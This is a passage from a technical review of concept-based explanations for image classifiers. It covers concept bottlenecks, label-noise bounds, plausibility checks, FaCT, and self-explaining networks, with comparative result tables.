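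Earlier work on random concepts had shown that accuracy does not reveal this failure. Schmalwasser and colleagues add that recovering the whole embedding may take far fewer random concepts than the embedding has dimensions, because embeddings tend to occupy only a small part of the embedding space. On CIFAR-100, bottlenecks with concepts from standard sources were only marginally more accurate than bottlenecks with the same number of random concepts.

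They identify two causes of wrong concepts. One is that developers often learn the concepts from a separate collection of labelled images. A direction for "striped" learned from abstract patterns may not work for photographs of animals. To limit the resulting error, they adapt a bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

$$J_{\text{task}} \;\le\; J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat d + \Omega + \lambda$$

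$J_{\text{task}}$ is the average absolute error of the concept scores on the images of interest, and $J_{\text{aux}}$ is the same error on the labelled collection. The term $\Omega$ accounts for the limited number of images, and $\lambda$ is the combined error of the best single rule for both collections. Schmalwasser and colleagues assume that $\lambda$ is negligible because the concept means the same thing in both collections.

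The remaining term, $\hat d$, measures how different the two collections are. It is estimated by training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier's error rate is $\epsilon$, then $\hat d \approx 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$. When the classifier can only guess, $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and $\hat d$ is zero. When it makes no mistakes, $\hat d$ is 2, and the bound on the concept scores' error, which includes half of $\hat d$, is at least 1. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have an error larger than 1 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing in the cases that matter most.

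The estimate is still useful for comparing collections. It requires no concept labels for the images of interest, and its correlation with the actual errors was above 0.9 in experiments with four collections. That high correlation may be partly due to comparisons of a collection with itself, where the estimate and the actual error are both close to zero.

The other cause is faulty labels. Developers can avoid a separate collection by having another model label the concepts in their own images. Let $\tilde c(x)$ be that model's label, $c^*(x)$ the true one, $\pi(x)$ the learned concept score and $f(x)$ the embedding. For the usual losses, training stops when the average of $(\pi - \tilde c)\,f$ is zero. At that point, the gradient of the loss on the true labels is proportional to

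$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\pi - c^*)\,f\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c - c^*)\,f\big].$$

If this is zero, training on the true labels would not have changed anything. That happens when the labels are correct, or when their errors are unrelated to the embedding. Errors such as labelling a boat wherever there is water are related to the embedding, so the concept layer learns the wrong concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore propose measuring both the size of the label errors and their correlation with each number in the embedding.

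### Perfect accuracy, useless concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested these ideas on artificial images of single objects with a known shape, colour and texture, sorted into 36 classes. Besides the trained head, they ran a fixed head that applies the correct rule from concepts to classes. The fixed head cannot compensate for wrong concepts. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Source of the concept labels | Concepts | Class, trained head | Class, fixed head |
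|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels, very different images | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels, 25% with random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3, another pretrained image model | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained head was almost perfect in every case. With labels from Grounding DINO, the fixed head was hardly better than guessing, which would be right 3% of the time. The trained head must have relied on patterns in the scores that have little to do with the scores' names.

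Grounding DINO's 85% score for concepts is misleading too. Each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any given image, and a detector that seldom reports anything is usually right. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that Grounding DINO struggled to detect the concepts, and they attributed this to its training on natural photographs.

The row with random errors supports the claim that unsystematic mistakes do little harm, although not quite for the reason given. A random flip raises the label when the concept is absent and lowers it when the concept is present, so the errors depend on the concept, and therefore on the embedding. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the average label is 0.75 for images with the concept and 0.25 for images without it. The learned scores move towards the middle, but a threshold of 0.5 still separates the two groups.

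The proposed correlation measure also gave a questionable ranking. Averaged over concepts, the correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so Schmalwasser and colleagues prefer Grounding DINO as the labelling model by this criterion. Yet the fixed head did worst by far with Grounding DINO's labels and best with DINOv3's. The bottleneck trained on Grounding DINO's labels also had a different design, which may account for some of that gap. Still, such small differences in correlation are a poor basis for choosing a labelling model. The fixed head is a more convincing test, but it requires a known rule for deriving classes from concepts, and few real datasets have one.

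### A lake explained by a rat and a duck

When true concept labels are unavailable, researchers can at least check whether the concepts make sense for the class. Canizales and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judge which words in their vocabulary were relevant to each group of images. They call an explanation fully plausible if every concept marked with a plus is relevant and every concept marked with a minus is irrelevant.

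The explanations tended to be plausible, but a significant proportion were only partly so. Some of the implausible ones were among the five most widely shared in their group:

- "Fairy" and "coal", each on its own, for satellite images of annual crops.
- "Boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea" together, for ships.
- "Smoke", "rat" and "duck" together, for lakes or seas misclassified as forest.

CLIP had the highest share of plausible explanations, closely followed by ResNet18, and VGG19 had the lowest. Canizales and colleagues suggest that VGG19's low share may be due to the linear map between VGG19 and CLIP rather than the classifier's own logic. Their checks support this. In images of horned animals without wings, a detector's reading for "wings" was 0.003 in VGG19's original embeddings. Mapping the embeddings to CLIP's space and back, with nothing erased, raised it to 0.33, so the map had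 introduced a concept that was not in the pictures. For ResNet18, the reading rose only from 0.11 to 0.18.

A poor map cannot be the whole explanation, because CLIP is itself the classifier in every example listed, so the embeddings are already in CLIP's space. More likely causes are the erasure procedure or the vocabulary, which may have lacked better words for satellite images.

Concepts with a minus also get high plausibility scores easily. Most words in a vocabulary of several hundred are irrelevant to any one class, so a random word with a minus usually counts as fully plausible. This is probably why "flight" with a minus, which covers most of ResNet18's cars, counts as plausible.

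An implausible explanation can also be faithful, because a faithful explanation has to include any irrelevant things the classifier relies on. For example, the bottleneck that Rao and colleagues trained on birds used "beach" and "canoeing" to recognise water birds. "Rat" may therefore be evidence of a strange classifier or of a faulty method, and the plausibility score does not show which.

### Concepts inside the network

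FaCT avoids some of these doubts because its later layers receive only an embedding rebuilt from concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested whether the contributions it computes identify the concepts that matter. They deleted the concepts in ranked order, and the class score and accuracy fell much faster when the ranking used FaCT's contributions than when it used Sobol indices or gradient-based saliency. The advantage was largest in early layers.

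Deleting just a few concepts at one early layer made accuracy collapse. The researchers traced this to a small set of concepts that contribute to every decision. When they left those in place, FaCT's contributions still gave the best ranking. Such concepts may be essential to the computation, but they do little to explain why the network chose one class over another.

This is the kind of deletion test that Kumar and Ahuja consider unreliable. It also compares ways of ranking concepts within FaCT, so it does not show that FaCT is more faithful than post-hoc extraction from an ordinary network. SURF can't settle that question either, because it applies only to the final layer and uses one fixed importance per concept and class, whereas FaCT's weights change with every image.

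Building the concepts into the model lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3% in every configuration. The explanations can be long, however. FaCT allows 8, 16 or 32 active concepts at each position in the image, out of a total of 8,192 or 16,384, so one image can involve many more than 32.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also compared the consistency of FaCT's concepts with that of concepts from earlier methods. A concept is consistent if it responds to similar things in different images. To measure this, they used another pretrained network, DINOv2, to describe the regions where a concept is active, averaged the similarity of these descriptions over pairs of images, and subtracted the score of a random concept. FaCT's concepts were more consistent than those of the earlier methods, scoring 0.37 compared with 0.09 for the raw channels of the same kind of network.

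The 38 volunteers in a user study also found FaCT's concepts much easier to interpret than raw channels. Showing which pixels activated a concept raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point out of five. However, the detailed comparison covers concepts that scored 2.5 or less without this help, and concepts picked for their low ratings would tend to score somewhat higher with a second group of people even without it.

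A concept's label can be misleading even when the network depends on that concept by design, because naming is a separate step. The FaCT paper matched the method's concepts to common English words. A concept for "ball" was labeled "balls", but one that responds to people's limbs was labeled "flexible".

### Post-hoc and integrated methods side by side

None of the studies described so far reports constraint satisfaction, explanation size and coverage for both post-hoc and integrated extraction. Canizales and colleagues measured all three, but only for post-hoc extraction. Soria and colleagues measured the size of guaranteed explanations in several integrated designs, but not how many images share the same explanation. Kumar and Ahuja left integrated models out of their ranking, reasoning that a model that is its own explanation needs no faithfulness check. The results of Schmalwasser and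 colleagues show that the names of such a model's concepts still have to be checked.

The closest direct comparison is by Bassan and colleagues, although their explanations consist of input features, not concepts, and they did not measure coverage. They trained networks with two outputs, a class and a number between 0 and 1 for every feature. The features with a number of at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, each image passes through the network twice. On the second pass, the selected features keep their values and the others change. The training objective is

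$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{faith}} + \xi\,L_{\text{card}}.$$

The first term penalises wrong classes, the second penalises a change of class on the second pass, and the third penalises large explanations.

They compared these self-explaining networks with three post-hoc methods applied to networks with standard training. Anchors and SIS search for small sufficient sets, and gradient search optimises a mask over the image. Each cell gives the average share of the input in the explanation, then the share of test images whose predicted class stayed the same when an attack altered the remaining features within a fixed limit.

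| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Time per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0% / 97.5% | 20.9% / 86.5% | 20.3% / 88.9% | 119 s |
| SIS | 2.4% / 98.1% | 0.9% / 84.6% | 0.15% / 77.3% | 262 s |
| Gradient search | 40.4% / 97.6% | 60.7% / 92.4% | 79.0% / 90.9% | 267 s |
| Self-explaining network | 1.4% / 99.3% | 13.0% / 90.4% | 0.46% / 80.9% | 0.0001 s |

The self-explaining network was best on every measure only on MNIST's handwritten digits. On ImageNet, its explanations were tiny but less reliable than those of Anchors and gradient search. Once trained, it is much faster because it produces the explanation along with the prediction. Accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points on MNIST but fell by 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet. Bassan and colleagues note that weaker penalties would preserve accuracy but might make the explanations worse.

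These percentages are not guarantees, because an attack can miss a change that would alter the class. With no pixels held fixed, Wu and colleagues found that only 4% of one ordinary MNIST network's correct answers were safe from every change of up to 5%. In the table, SIS holds about 18 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels fixed, and 98% of the answers stay the same under attack. The networks differ, but the gap suggests the attack was fairly weak.

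The results also depend on what replaces the other pixels. For MNIST, Bassan and colleagues tried attacks, uniform random values and zeros:

| Method | Attack | Random values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 97.5% | 91.1% | 16.1% |
| SIS | 98.1% | 90.7% | 46.1% |
| Gradient search | 97.6% | 94.1% | 16.7% |
| Self-explaining network | 99.3% | 99.1% | 96.5% |

The same Anchors explanations are sufficient for nearly every digit under attack, but for fewer than one in six when the other pixels are set to zero. The results for self-explaining networks come from three separate networks, each trained with the same replacement used to test it, which gives them a considerable advantage.

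Their explanations also differ greatly in size, from 0.65% of the pixels (about five) with random values to 23.7% (about 186) with zeros. Bassan and colleagues suggest that zeros bias the network towards unrealistic images.

Another possible reason is that the network learns to encode the class in the positions of five background pixels. Background pixels are exactly zero, a value that uniform random numbers almost never take, so the second pass could detect the selected pixels and infer the class from their positions. If all the other pixels were set to zero instead, they would hide this code, and the network would have to select part of the digit itself. The training objective allows this code because it only requires the second pass to give the same class. With such a code, the selected pixels would be few and sufficient, but the first pass might never have used them to recognise the digit.
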